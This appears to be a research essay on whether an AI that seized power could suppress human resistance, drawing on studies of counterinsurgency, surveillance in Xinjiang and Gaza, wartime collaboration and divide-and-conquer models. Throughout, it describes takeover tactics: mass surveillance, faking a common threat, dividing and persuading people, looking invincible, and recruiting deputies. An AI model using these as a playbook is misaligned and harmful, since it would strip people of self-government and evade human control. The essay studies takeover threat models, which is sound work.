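The 101st's patrols handed out the number of an anonymous tip line. Weekly tips rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 by September and 370 by the following January, and the division used them to plan raids on particular people and weapons stores. The 4th tried to impress Iraqis with displays of armour. It arrested nearly 10,000 people, and the Army's inspector general found that the division's soldiers were "grabbing whole villages" because they couldn't tell who mattered. A river split the small city of Sharqat between the two divisions, and insurgents became more active on the 4th's side. The mayor repeatedly asked the Americans to put the whole city under the 101st, but they refused.

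Lyall and Wilson call this evidence suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. They surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines, and many of the internal records came from the 101st. The 4th would probably have faced more attacks even if it had patrolled on foot, because its area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, while the 101st's included many Kurds, most of whom had welcomed the invasion. The 101st's success also didn't last long after it left. In November 2004, insurgents overran much of Mosul, the largest city in its old area.

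### Armour and civilian deaths

Later researchers have disputed the claim that mechanised armies harm more innocent people. In *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, Van Wie and Walden (2023) found significantly lower civilian casualties around mechanised units in Iraq than around units on foot. Van Wie suggests in *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* that armour gives a crew time to identify the target, check with its commander and aim a stabilised gun, whereas soldiers on foot who come under fire have to shoot back immediately and may call in artillery or aircraft. He thinks this difference probably spared hundreds of Iraqis between 2004 and 2008.

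Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, studied civil conflicts around the world from 1989 to 2016 and found no clear relationship between how mechanised a government's army was and how many civilians it deliberately killed. He suggests that mechanised armies know less but fight better, so more civilians choose to side with them and they need to coerce fewer people. Rebels, however, killed more civilians when they faced a more mechanised army. Going from almost no armoured vehicles to a very high level predicted 190 more civilians killed by rebels in one of his models and 590 more in another. Rebels who are losing ground may have to take by force what people used to give them willingly. If a powerful AI had the same effect on human resisters, their violence might drive civilians to inform on them, even if the AI did nothing to win those civilians over.

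Military strength doesn't reliably protect civilians either. Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, calls it a "double-edged sword". Weak armies kill civilians because their soldiers are desperate, disobedient or unable to identify the right targets. But a strong army is much less reassuring when its government has a strategic or ideological reason to harm them.

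Lyall and Wilson's main claim is about who wins, and none of this refutes it. A tank crew can shoot carefully and still not know who planted a bomb. Van Wie's best example of a successful armoured unit is an American brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and attacked close to 100 times a day. The brigade cleared the streets with tanks, then set up 12 outposts around the city and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie concludes that how commanders use their forces matters more than the equipment. But local politics helped too. Shapiro and Weidmann cite evidence that people in many parts of the surrounding province turned against al-Qaeda because of its violence, which would have led them to give the Americans information whether or not the brigade had tanks.

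### Robots on patrol

A robot army would be the extreme case of mechanisation, since it would have no soldiers. It would have no reason to buy anything from villagers and wouldn't share the dangers they faced. American soldiers told Lyall and Wilson that Iraqis spoke more freely to troops who shared their risks. By this reasoning, an AI's army might learn even less from local people than the 4th Infantry Division did.

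But most of the reasons tanks separate armies from people don't apply to robots. A tank needs a crew of four, who can't be out talking to shopkeepers, while a walking robot needs no crew. Armies put soldiers behind armour to keep them alive, and the 101st lost 50 more soldiers than the 4th while gathering better information. An AI that cared little about losing machines could put one on every street corner. The machines could speak the local language and remember every conversation. They also wouldn't have to leave. Officers of the 101st noticed that tips declined towards the end of their deployment, because Iraqis expected them to go and didn't yet trust the division that would replace them.

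An AI would also have more freedom in designing its forces. Lyall and Wilson think states keep buying tanks partly because two world wars convinced them that a modern army has tanks, and partly because their industries are set up to build them. An AI with no rival armies left to fight could design its machines purely for policing. The AI might be good at the restraint that Van Wie and Walden describe, since a robot that doesn't fear death can wait to be sure before it shoots. Their theory covers only units that respect the laws of war, but an AI that didn't respect those laws might still hold its fire for practical reasons.

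People might still refuse to talk to the robots, or lie to them. Whether this is a serious problem for the AI depends on how much it can learn without anyone's help.

### Phones in Iraq

The spread of mobile phones in Iraq gave researchers a way to study this. Phones let insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs remotely, but they also let civilians report insurgents and let armies track and listen to both. Shapiro and Weidmann compared violence before and after each new tower began operating between 2004 and 2009. In areas with no previous coverage, violence fell by about 40 percent of its average level. Towers that only added capacity to an existing network had no such effect on roadside bombs, so the drop probably came from the new coverage rather than from some other change that accompanied tower construction. A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which is very little by the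 standards of that war.

Their result supports Shulman only in part, because the fall has two possible explanations. One is that the Americans could track phones and intercept calls, as they did to find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The other is that civilians could call in tips from home without meeting anyone. The occupation authority had budgeted nearly $10 million to advertise its tip line, promising that people could "fight the war in secret". Shapiro and Weidmann couldn't separate the explanations because the records of tips and intercepts are secret. An AI could clearly track phones, but a tip line would help it only if people wanted to call.

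Phones haven't reduced violence everywhere. Shapiro and Weidmann discuss a study of Africa in which new coverage raised the chance of recorded armed conflict in an area by half to one percentage point the next year. They suspect some of the increase came from better reporting, since journalists hear about more attacks once people can phone out. But they also note that many African governments can't do much with the information phones provide. Shapiro and Siegel point out in *Coordination and security* that insurgents disagreed about which side phones helped. Those in Afghanistan and India attacked the networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to maintain them. The Taliban ordered companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers couldn't call in tips.

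An AI that ran the phone network would have a large advantage over all of these governments, because it could listen to every call in every language and cut off anyone it suspected. Insurgents who thought phones helped them, as Iraqi insurgents did, would be making a serious mistake.

### China, Gaza and occupied Ukraine

China's surveillance is probably the closest to what Shulman has in mind. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) found that where the state introduced digital surveillance, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Rulers who can identify their opponents have less need to use public goods to keep everyone else content.

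The most intensive surveillance has been in Xinjiang, where the authorities combined camera footage, phone data and police records in one system that flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that people could attract suspicion by using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours or no longer using a smartphone. Where nearly everyone carries a phone, people who leave theirs at home to escape surveillance can draw attention to themselves. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and arrested another 706.

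China says Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016. This is the strongest evidence for Shulman's view, but it's hard to know how much the technology contributed. The state also detained perhaps a million people, which would suppress most insurgencies even if it chose them badly. And it used many human watchers, including more than a million officials who regularly stayed in local homes. Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends less on advanced equipment than on the Communist Party's huge network of police and informers. An AI would have to recruit such a network or do without one.

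Gaza is a harder test, because Israel faced an armed organisation that had spent years preparing to avoid Israeli sensors. Israel controlled the airspace and could monitor much of the phone traffic, but Hamas still surprised it on 7 October 2023. In the war that followed, an AI system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to Israeli intelligence officers interviewed by +972 Magazine (2024). The officers said that a sample check had found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking sources.

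Even if the 90 percent figure was right, the killing was far less selective than that. In 2025, the Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted around 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures, and some fighters who died may not have been on the list. An army that bombs a suspect at home will usually kill his family too, however accurately it has identified him. An AI with small drones might be able to kill only the suspect.

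Israel also struggled to find people underground. In two years of war, its forces rescued only eight living hostages out of roughly 250, in a territory about 40 kilometres long, partly because they feared that raids would get hostages killed. Still, Hamas hid and moved hostages for months at a time beneath one of the most closely watched places in the world. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas fighters quickly reappeared on the streets.

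In occupied Ukraine, Russian forces have searched phones, taken fingerprints and questioned residents in a process known as filtration. Resistance has mostly consisted of sabotage, assassinations and reports on Russian positions, and it hasn't grown into a large guerrilla war. Surveillance may be part of the reason, though the open terrain and the flight of many residents also matter. Ukraine's government set up a chatbot through which people have sent hundreds of thousands of reports on Russian troops and equipment. Residents can do a lot of damage this way without weapons, because an army outside the occupied territory can act on their reports. After a complete AI takeover there would be no such army, and resisters would have to do the damage themselves.

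### How insurgents adapt

Insurgents also change their methods when a ruler learns to counter them. The best record of this comes from the Taliban's roadside bombs. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) examines 94,679 military records from 2006 to 2014, covering bombs that exploded, bombs that soldiers found first and stores of bomb materials. The United States was spending roughly $4 billion a year on research into countermeasures, and had set aside another $50 billion for blast-resistant vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. Yet the bombs were about as likely to explode at the end of the period as at the beginning, and those that exploded were about as dangerous to coalition troops.

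A simple bomb explodes when a vehicle drives over a pressure plate, so the Americans pushed a heavy roller ahead of the vehicle to set it off first. The Taliban then buried the explosive some distance behind the plate, so that it went off under the vehicle when the roller reached the plate. The Americans spent $2.3 billion on jammers to block radio signals, and the insurgents changed the trigger. When the Americans brought metal detectors, the Taliban built bombs with almost no metal in them, and the Americans had to send ground-penetrating radar.

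Trebbi and colleagues use a simple model to explain how such a poor opponent could keep up. If *A* is the insurgents' ability to attack and *D* is the government's ability to defend, an attack succeeds with probability

*A* / (*A* + *D*).

Each side adds to its ability by investing and by studying what the other side has deployed. A rich government deploys more, so the insurgents have more to study. In the two-period version of the model, insurgents with a tenth of the government's resources can keep their success rate constant even if they learn only a hundredth as much from each unit of the other side's equipment. That rate can still be low, and the government's spending probably wasn't wasted, because without it the bombs would have become more effective.

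An AI might break this pattern by learning much faster. The Americans took months or years to develop and ship a countermeasure. An AI could perhaps study a new kind of bomb and change the behaviour of every robot the same day, so that the insurgents' new method worked only once. The model suggests that insurgents facing an enemy that learns much faster have a reason to hold back early on, since every attack teaches the enemy something. They would save their best methods for a moment when one success could matter a great deal.

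The Taliban could also learn in safety in Pakistan, where most full-time fighters went in winter. Bombs exploded less often in those months, and Trebbi and colleagues think the best bomb makers were among those who left. If so, a fairly small number of specialists had much of the insurgents' skill, and an AI that ruled both sides of the border could hunt them all year.

Insurgents can also redesign a bomb more easily than they can change how they live. Someone who wants to avoid an AI's sensors has to give up phones, cars, bank accounts and busy streets, and so does everyone they work with. Osama bin Laden hid for years in a Pakistani town without a phone or an internet connection, but he had great difficulty running an organisation from there, and the Americans eventually found him by following his courier.

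Shulman is therefore probably right about large insurgencies. Thousands of fighters have to recruit, train, eat and pass messages, and an AI that controlled the phone networks and had cheap machines everywhere should be able to find most of them. But a few people who trust one another and communicate only in person give sensors very little to detect until they act, so he goes too far if he means that nobody could resist.

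### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an AI rules one million people, 1,000 of whom are resisting. It has a system that flags 99 percent of resisters, which is far better than any known system for detecting insurgents. The share of flagged people who are actually resisting depends mostly on how often the system flags innocent people.

| Innocent people flagged | Resisters flagged | Innocent people flagged (number) | Share of flagged people who resist |
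|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 100 | 91% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, ten of every eleven people flagged are innocent, because there are 999 innocent people for every resister. The officers' estimate for Lavender is close to the second row. But militants presumably make up more than one in a thousand people in Gaza, and in that case a system could have a considerably higher false-alarm rate and still be right about 90 percent of the people it flags.

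An AI could get from the first row to the second by rechecking everyone it flagged. If the second check were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would clear 99 percent of the innocent people it rechecked, and the system would still catch 98 percent of the resisters. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistake. For example, both may flag a woman because she visits her brother every week and he is a resister, even though she knows nothing about it.

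The AI would also need a way to discover its errors. The 4th Infantry Division could release prisoners who turned out to be harmless. An AI that killed everyone it flagged would have very little evidence of how many were innocent, and could keep making the same mistakes for years.

An AI that cared nothing for innocent people would still mind these errors if it wanted people to obey, because, as Zhukov argues, fear works only if obeying keeps people safe. Let *D* be the chance that it punishes a resister and *F* the chance that it punishes someone who obeys. If the punishment costs a person *P* and resisting is worth *B* to them, someone who thinks only of their own interests obeys when

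(*D* − *F*) × *P* > *B*.

Cruelty increases *P*, but it can't help if *D* and *F* are equal, because the left side is then zero however terrible the punishment.

A single check with a 1 percent false-alarm rate doesn't come close to this. Nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent, but an obedient person has only a 1 percent chance of being punished, while a resister has a 99 percent chance. Most people would obey if they knew those figures, but they wouldn't know them. They would see that most of the neighbours who had disappeared had done nothing wrong, and might conclude that their own behaviour made no difference.

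Constant surveillance makes the problem worse because it gives the system more chances to be wrong. If the AI checks everyone every day and its errors are independent, a daily false-alarm rate of 1 percent flags 97 percent of innocent people within a year, so obeying offers almost no protection. At a daily rate of 0.01 percent, under 4 percent are flagged. People then still have a strong reason to obey, but there are about 36,000 false alarms among the million. Real errors would fall repeatedly on the same unusual people, so fewer would be affected, but those people would have very little to lose by resisting.

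How accurately the AI has to identify resisters also depends on what it wants from people. An AI that only wanted to protect a few sites could ban people from the surrounding land and attack anyone who came close. It wouldn't need to know anyone's loyalties, and people would know how to stay safe.

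## Nationalism, collaboration and human unity

A ruler that few people want to resist has much less need to hunt for resisters. In most modern occupations, nationalism, the belief that a nation should govern itself, has kept people willing to resist. Edelstein thinks this creates a dilemma for occupiers, because an occupation takes years to succeed, but people become more impatient to govern themselves the longer it lasts. Even a small nationalist minority can make the occupier's losses unacceptable. The occupier then has to either leave too early, and perhaps come back later, or stay and accept losses it can't justify.

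### When people accept an occupier

Edelstein gives three conditions that make a successful occupation possible: the occupied people recognise that they need the occupation, they and the occupier see a common threat to the territory, and the occupier credibly guarantees that it will promptly withdraw and return control to a local government.

People are most likely to recognise that they need an occupier's help after a war has ruined their country and discredited its government. After 1945 the Americans won over many people in Japan, which was in ruins, but largely failed to do so in southern Korea, which the war had hardly damaged and which had just been freed from Japanese rule. Among Edelstein's cases, five of the seven occupations where the population wanted help succeeded, and eleven of the thirteen where it did not need help failed.

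Occupations that had a common threat did even better. Six of the seven succeeded, and the seventh partly did. John McCloy, who governed the American zone of Germany from 1949, recalled that "we could do no wrong" in Berlin, where people feared the Russians most, while Germans further away criticised the Americans freely. A threat from inside the territory has the opposite effect, and five of the six occupations that faced one failed.

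These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because all seven common threats date from the start of the Cold War. At least four of the five successes in which people wanted help also had the Soviet threat, so it is hard to tell which condition led to success.

The promise to leave is the hardest to arrange. People will believe a deadline only if the occupier would suffer for missing it, and if they do believe it, the occupier's enemies can wait. Sharing the occupation with other states makes a promise more credible, because those states presumably don't all want an empire. But they may quarrel, as they did in the Rhineland. Edelstein prefers a gradual handover that depends on good behaviour. As the Allies advanced up Italy from 1943, they returned more and more of the south to Italian control, which showed people further north what cooperation would bring.

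### Which conditions an AI could meet or imitate

An AI could probably create the need for its own rule. Edelstein points out that an occupier can do this through the way it fights the war. An AI that had wrecked the power grid could offer repairs that no one else was able to make. It might not even have to deceive people about who did the damage, since the Germans and the Japanese knew who had bombed them. In a gradual takeover, the need would arise without any destruction. If AI systems already ran the hospitals and the food supply, many people would reasonably fear their removal.

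If an AI had overthrown every government, no foreign state would be left to fear, so a common threat would be easier to fake than to find. The AI could point to a pandemic, to other AIs or to violent human factions. The threat would not have to be real, but people would have to believe in it. Yoshida Shigeru, the Japanese prime minister, thanked the Americans for keeping the Soviet Union out of Hokkaido, although Edelstein cites evidence that Stalin had already abandoned Japan to them. In Egypt, Britain worried about French control of the Suez Canal, but the Egyptians wanted no Europeans there at all. After an AI takeover, most people would presumably see the AI as the main danger.

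An AI that took over could still offer to protect some people from others. Edelstein's evidence suggests that occupations of divided countries tend to fail, but the occupiers he studied wanted to leave a stable country behind. A ruler that planned to stay might accept a divided one.

An AI that meant to keep power could not honestly promise to leave. It could promise a smaller concession, such as self-government for towns that did not resist, but people would find that promise as hard to enforce as a deal over labour.

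### Winning acceptance by governing well

The sociologist Michael Hechter has a theory that suits rulers who intend to stay. In his book *Alien Rule* and a talk, *Legitimating Alien Rule*, he argues that people can come to accept outsiders who govern effectively and fairly. He counts a government as effective if it delivers a growing economy and plenty of public goods that fit the people's culture, and as fair if it follows procedural justice, giving people a proper hearing and treating like cases alike.

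In medieval Genoa, feuding families hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern the city. He had no relatives or allies there, so each family could trust him not to favour another. In the Japanese empire, resistance to Japanese rule was weaker in Taiwan than in Korea. *Resistance to Alien Rule in Taiwan and Korea* (Hechter, Matesan and Hale, 2009) attributes this to fairer government and better opportunities for the local elite in Taiwan. The comparison is imperfect because Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had been a Chinese province, so Koreans had a state of their own to restore.

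Hechter (2014) concedes in the book's conclusion that the record of alien rulers "often has been lamentable", but he claims that acceptance depends more on their conduct than on their origin. The opposite view, that people reject alien rulers for being alien, had little empirical support when Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016) set out to test it in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers*.

An AI might be very good at the first half of Hechter's formula, perhaps offering better medicine and faster growth than any government has. It would also belong to no clan, party or nation, which was the podestà's main qualification. But the Genoese invited the podestà, he served a short term, and officials could examine his conduct when it ended. An AI that had seized power would have accepted none of these limits. Fair procedure also requires a ruler to admit and correct errors, and a ruler that acted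 on thousands of false alarms would quickly lose its reputation for fairness.

An AI would also have little reason to take this trouble once it no longer needed human workers.

### Collaboration in Western Europe

The German occupations in the Second World War are a hard test of the idea that people instinctively resist foreign rule, because the occupied countries were proud of their independence and Germany was an exceptionally brutal ruler.

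In Denmark the king and an elected government stayed in office for more than three years of German occupation. The country held a parliamentary election in March 1943, and the local Nazi party won about 2 percent of the vote. Hardly anyone supported the occupier's ideology, but most people went on working and obeying the law. The arrangement broke down that August after a wave of strikes and sabotage.

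According to the book chapter *initial choices and conditions*, the Dutch government adopted guidelines in 1937–38 for how the country's leaders should behave under occupation. Dutch officials mostly stayed in their posts after the invasion, hoping to shield the public from something worse. Their well-kept population registers then helped the Germans find and deport Jews, and the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population.

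France had a large army, a strong national tradition and bitter memories of earlier German invasions. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) argue in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* that French nationalism nevertheless failed to produce wholesale resistance, because of competition between French political groups and the international situation. They add that nationalism can lead people to acquiesce or collaborate. A French nationalist who thought that Germany had won the war and that the left had ruined France could see working with the Germans as patriotic.

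Marshal Pétain, the head of the Vichy government, was a national hero for his defence of Verdun in 1916. *Heroes and villains* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, discusses an economics article which found that towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun later produced 7 percent more active Nazi collaborators per head. The finding is disputed, and the difference is modest. If it is right, people followed a man they trusted into something they might otherwise have refused. An AI could likewise win cooperation through a human whom people trust.

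Collaborators also kept their own aims. French counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942, and several dozen of them were executed, according to a book discussed in Reviews in History. Controlling collaborators is a separate problem from recruiting them, and Germany had little trouble recruiting them.

These cases are uncertain guides for two reasons. Many people collaborated because they expected Germany to win, and grew less willing as it began to lose. After a complete AI takeover, no outside army would be coming to liberate people, so collaboration might last longer. But Germany also offered Western Europeans a tolerable life if they complied. It offered the Poles almost nothing, and Poland had no collaborating government and raised an underground army of several hundred thousand. An AI that gave people no reason to cooperate would probably face resistance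 closer to Poland's.

### The line across France

The armistice of 1940 created what looked like a natural experiment on collaboration by dividing France into a zone that the Germans governed directly and a zone under Vichy. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, argued that the exact course of the demarcation line was locally arbitrary, so communes (the smallest French municipalities) just to either side of it should have differed only in who governed them. They used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a jump in the outcome at a boundary.

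They concluded that handing authority to Vichy had significantly lowered resistance, which they attribute to co-optation. Political groups that gained a share of power were less likely to resist, and violent resistance was stronger where the groups Vichy had shut out were dominant.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the two sides also differed in their railways. Saboteurs most often targeted railways, and double-track lines, which the German army needed for moving troops, were much more common on the German side. This was partly deliberate, since the Germans had drawn the line to keep strategic railways in their own zone, as Kocher and Monteiro explain in a summary of their research, *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*.

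The table gives the average number of acts of sabotage per commune within ten kilometres of the line, using Ferwerda and Miller's own records. The first and last rows are calculated from figures in Kocher and Monteiro's appendix.

| | German side | Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
| All communes | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| Communes with a double-track railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Communes without one | 0.12 | 0.09 |
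| Share of communes with a double-track railway | 33% | 12% |

The German side had two and a half times as much sabotage, but nearly all of the gap disappears when communes with similar railways are compared. If a third of the Vichy communes had had a double-track railway, as on the German side, their average would have been about 0.93. Neither of the remaining differences is statistically significant. Kocher and Monteiro found a similar pattern for armed attacks on Germans and collaborators.

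The design had another weakness. Ferwerda and Miller had to drop the communes that the line ran through, because the records don't show which side of the line an event took place on. Those were the best places for the comparison. Of the 119 communes centred within two and a half kilometres of the line, 106 are missing from the analysis.

Kocher and Monteiro's criticism seems right about the original estimate, but it does not prove that self-government made no difference. Only 71 communes in the ten-kilometre band had a double-track railway, and the margin of error on the gap between 2.81 and 2.61 is more than two events either way, so the data do not rule out a fairly large effect. In 2015, Ferwerda and Miller responded to an early version of the criticism. *Lines of Demarcation* argues more generally that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research that supports it.

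The finding about railways may be more useful for thinking about AI takeover. Resisters attacked the occupier's supply lines regardless of who governed the nearest town, often in coordination with the Allies. An AI that depended on exposed power lines could expect attacks on them even where local people governed themselves.

Both teams also found that French domestic politics affected who resisted. In early results from a larger database, Kocher and Monteiro found more violence, by both the Germans and the resistance, in places with many political extremists. They think this supports historians who describe much of the violence as a "Franco-French War", in which the right used German protection to attack the left.

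### Whether a non-human ruler would unite people

An AI would be foreign to everyone. In occupied France, Germany could appeal to conservatives who feared communism, but no human community shares an AI's origins, and none could expect its children to grow up in the ruling group. On this view, an AI ruler would be humanity's first common enemy and would face something like nationalism on behalf of the whole species.

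Some psychological evidence points this way. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants in total. People reminded of robot workers expressed less prejudice against other races and religions, apparently because differences between humans seemed smaller next to the difference between humans and machines. There are occasional political examples too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Its signatories included both Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

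However, signing a statement is easy, and robot workers can also divide people. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found that people who felt threatened by automation also tended to be more hostile to immigrants. Competition for jobs may divide people even while the machines make them feel more alike.

Those who expect division can also point out that nationalism took more than the presence of foreigners. Nations have schools, armies, newspapers and stories about past wars that help people act together. Humanity as a whole has very few such institutions, and an AI that controlled communications could prevent new ones from forming. Nationalism itself might also hinder unity, since two countries that have fought over a border for decades will not necessarily trust each other because an AI now rules both.

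An AI could even benefit from belonging to no group, because each side in an old quarrel could hope to win its favour, much as the Genoese families could all accept a podestà from outside the city. It could also approach people individually instead of making one offer to a whole nation. It could offer one person medicine for a sick parent, threaten another and tell a third that resistance would only help a rival group.

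People could hate the AI almost unanimously and still fail to act together. Almost all the Danes who voted in 1943 opposed the Nazis.

### A model of divide and conquer

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give a formal account of how this can happen. They model a political struggle between people who want to restrict AI that replaces humans and a human-led movement that wants no such restrictions. But the mathematics applies to any two sides, so it can also describe people resisting an AI ruler.

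The resisters are split into *m* equal parts and their opponent into *n* parts. The two sides fight a series of battles, always one part against one part. A win takes over a part of the enemy's territory and a loss gives one up, until one side has nothing left. The opponent's total strength is *s* times that of the resisters, and each part gets an equal share of its own side's strength. The odds in each battle are proportional to the strength of the two parts that fight it. The resisters then win the whole conflict with probability

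*q* = (1 − *x*ᵐ) / (1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ), where *x* = *sm*/*n*.

Suppose that the AI is completely united (*n* = 1) and twice as strong as humanity as a whole (*s* = 2).

| Parts the resisters are split into | Chance that they win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 200 (roughly one for each country) | 0.25% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best against a sufficiently strong opponent. Some division can help against a weak or badly divided opponent, because the resisters can then lose a part and keep fighting.

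The second half of the model asks whether people would unite. Uniting requires each member to pay a cost *c* at once. If the resisters win, each member gains a benefit *b* in every later period, which the member discounts at a rate *r*. A member agrees to go from *m*₀ parts to a smaller number *m*₁ if

(*b*/*c*) × (*q*(*m*₁) − *q*(*m*₀)) / (eʳ − 1) ≥ 1.

Every member has a veto. Park and Tegmark read five reasons for refusing out of this inequality:

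- Myopic members have a high *r* and so care little about later benefits.
- Naive members underestimate *b* compared with *c*.
- Collaborationist members think that they will gain if the other side wins, so their *b* is negative and they refuse even if uniting costs them nothing.
- Defeatist members think *s* is so large that unity would make no difference.
- Complacent members think *s* is so small that it isn't needed.

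For example, if two groups were deciding whether to merge against the opponent in the table, a member who discounts the future at 5 percent a year would accept a loss of up to 1.9 years' worth of the benefit in order to merge. If that member wrongly believed that the AI was 100 times as strong as humanity, the limit would be about a tenth of a year's worth. An AI could therefore gain a lot from looking invincible, even if it wasn't.

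The model's assumptions push its result in both directions. Requiring everyone's consent is too strict, since a resistance movement can start with a few people and grow, and one collaborator can't veto it. But the veto also means that nobody in the model can benefit from unity without contributing to it, while in occupied France most people who stayed out of the resistance were liberated along with everyone else. The model also has the two sides fight one part at a time, which builds in the main disadvantage of being divided. It leaves out the possibility that separate groups could stretch a ruler's forces thin by attacking many places at once.

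Park and Tegmark offer illustrative evidence, which they call preliminary. They quote remarks by AI executives that could encourage each of the five attitudes, but note that the remarks don't prove an intention to divide anyone. They also describe industry campaigns such as Keep America Beautiful, which packaging companies founded and which encouraged people to blame litter on individuals instead of packaging. These examples show that divide and conquer happens, but not how often it works.

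### Persuasion by AI

Several of the model's quantities are beliefs, and AI systems are already good at changing beliefs. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. It found that the methods that made an AI model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

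Knowing that a machine wrote a message may not protect people much from being persuaded by it. In a study of about 1,600 Americans, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) told some participants that a policy argument came from an AI, and found that this label did not make the argument less persuasive. This is some evidence against Weisiger's expectation that people will resist harder when they suspect machine-made propaganda, but participants were not told that the AI was an enemy.

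These experiments were very different from life under AI rule. The participants agreed to take part, had no reason to fear or hate the system, and could stop whenever they liked. Giving to a charity is also much easier than informing on a neighbour. An AI ruler would have advantages that the experiments lacked, such as years of conversations with the same person and control over what else that person heard. But people who had lost relatives in the takeover might refuse to listen at all. The studies make it plausible that an AI could weaken resistance slightly, for example by making more people defeatist, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could win over a hostile population.

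### Attachment and hostility

A few people are already attached to AI systems in a way that looks like loyalty. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it to paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026 despite further protests. By the company's count, about 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

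These people liked a product that a company had designed to be agreeable and that had never harmed them. Nobody knows how many would stay loyal to an AI that had overthrown their government. But a ruler doesn't need many helpers, and some of the AI's first helpers could come from this group.

Hostility is much more common. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Opinion varies a good deal between countries. Across 25 countries Pew surveyed that year, a median of 34 percent of people were mainly concerned, but in South Korea the figure was 16 percent.

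These answers concern chatbots, jobs and the companies behind them, so they are also weak evidence about how people would respond to an AI in power. A violent takeover would probably make hostility nearly universal within days, whatever people had told Pew. A gradual one might not. The surveys are more informative about that case because the respondents are already living through the early stages of something similar, and many say they use the systems despite being worried.

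## Delegates, copies and rival AIs

Most occupiers have left much of the governing to local people, as Britain did in Egypt and Germany did in Vichy France. This saves troops but makes the occupier depend on people with their own goals. An AI ruler could have the same problem with human deputies and perhaps even with copies of itself. It might also face other AIs that wanted power.

### Working through deputies

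Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal wants a job done, and an agent does it for them. The agent bears the effort and the risk, and usually knows better than the principal how well the job is going.

*Proxy Wars* (Berman and Lake, 2019) applies the idea to countries that work through local allies, which it calls "indirect control". Its cases range from wartime Denmark to Iraq after 2003. It finds that allies usually comply when the stronger country offers rewards and punishments that suit the ally's domestic politics. If the two sides want very different things, the stronger country has to do the job itself or give up.

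Even a ruler with plenty to offer can struggle, because it sees only part of what its deputy does and neither side can bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose a job costs the deputy *e* in effort and danger. The ruler has promised a reward *w*, which the deputy expects to receive with probability *q*. A deputy who neglects the job gets caught with probability *p*, loses the reward and expects a punishment *P*. Doing the job is then worth *qw* − *e*, and neglecting it is worth (1 − *p*)*qw* − *pP*, so the deputy does it when

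*p*(*qw* + *P*) > *e*.

If a ruler catches only one neglectful deputy in five, the reward for good work and the punishment for neglect must together be worth more than five times the effort, but only slightly more than the effort if the ruler catches 95 percent. Close watching achieves nothing if the deputy expects neither reward nor punishment.

### The Afghan army

The United States spent nearly $90 billion over two decades on an Afghan army and police force that was supposed to fight without American help. In August 2021 the Taliban captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days. SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, published its final review, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed*, in 2023. Its interim review in 2022 had called two presidents' decision to withdraw American forces the single most important factor in the collapse, according to the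 American broadcaster VOA.

The Americans found it hard to tell how good the Afghan forces were. Their payroll system could not keep out fictitious soldiers, so the official strength of about 300,000 was unreliable. During the surge in American troops, the Pentagon changed its way of measuring Afghan progress five times. Even so, in 2014 the American commander in Afghanistan warned the Senate that the Afghan forces would begin to deteriorate once foreign troops left, and that only the pace was in doubt.

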